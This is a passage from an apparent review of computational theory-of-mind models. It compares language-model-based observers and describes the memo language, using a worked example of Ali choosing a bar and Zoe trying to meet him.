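| LAIP | Language model, for each written hypothesis | Yes | Possible if a hypothesis describes one |
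| PIP-ToM | Language model, adjusted for evidence | Yes | Only if the language model expects them |
| Construction robot | Language model | Not modelled separately | Only if the language model expects them |

Researchers who use a formula know exactly which errors the observer allows for, but they have to write those errors in. A language model's estimates could in principle allow for almost any error, though nobody knows which ones they include. A language model could instead read that someone "always means to leave early and never does" and choose a suitable planner from a library, such as the naive and sophisticated agents of Evans and colleagues. The planner would make the assumption explicit, so researchers could test it.

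### Theory of mind as a programming language

In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) propose that a theory of mind is like a small programming language, and that thinking about a particular situation amounts to writing a program in it. Programs for different scenes would then share the same language. Their example is memo, a language for modelling how people reason about each other. Its basic words include "knows", "wants", "thinks", "chooses" and "observes".

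Suppose Ali picks a bar after work. He likes good bars but doesn't want to walk far. In memo, a programmer writes that Ali

`chooses(b in Bars, wpp=exp(quality(b) - distance(b)))`

where "wpp" means "with probability proportional to". This is noisy rationality again. If the tavern has a quality of 3 and a distance of 1, and the only other bar has a quality of 3 and a distance of 3, Ali goes to the tavern with probability 0.88.

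Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know where he will be. The programmer puts Ali's choice inside Zoe's "thinks" statement and gives her a utility of 10 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Her expected utility is 8.8 at the tavern and 1.2 at the other bar, so she almost certainly goes to the tavern. They meet with probability 0.88, because Ali may go to the other bar.

It is easy to get this wrong in WebPPL, the language that Evans and colleagues used. If the programmer adds Zoe's wish to meet Ali as a weight on both of their locations, the program raises the probability of every outcome in which they meet, including those in which both go to the other bar. It then predicts that they will almost certainly meet, as though Zoe could read Ali's mind or control where he goes. WebPPL runs this program without an error because it doesn't record which person makes which choice. In memo, every choice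 and belief belongs to a particular person, so if the programmer forgets to average over Zoe's uncertainty, memo reports an error and doesn't run the program.

Chandra and colleagues argue that these restrictions make memo a theory. A general language like Python can express any model of other minds, including impossible ones, so it isn't a theory of how minds work. Memo is also more flexible than a fixed network of beliefs, desires and actions, because the same few words can describe any number of people and any depth of thinking about each other's thoughts. A smaller version of the language could represent a three-year-old who doesn't yet understand false beliefs, which would let researchers state exactly what a child gains later.

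The evidence for the proposal is mostly worked examples and memo's usefulness to researchers, and several laboratories already use it. This shows that the language can express many models of social reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that people's minds contain anything similar.

Memo's treatment of error depends on what the programmer writes. The weight after "wpp" doesn't have to be the exponential of a sensible utility, so a programmer could make Ali discount distant rewards hyperbolically and stop at a worse bar on the way. Memo's rules prevent mind-reading, but they don't determine whether Ali is likely to give in to temptation. That knowledge has to come from outside the language, as it does from outside the inference program in LIRAS.
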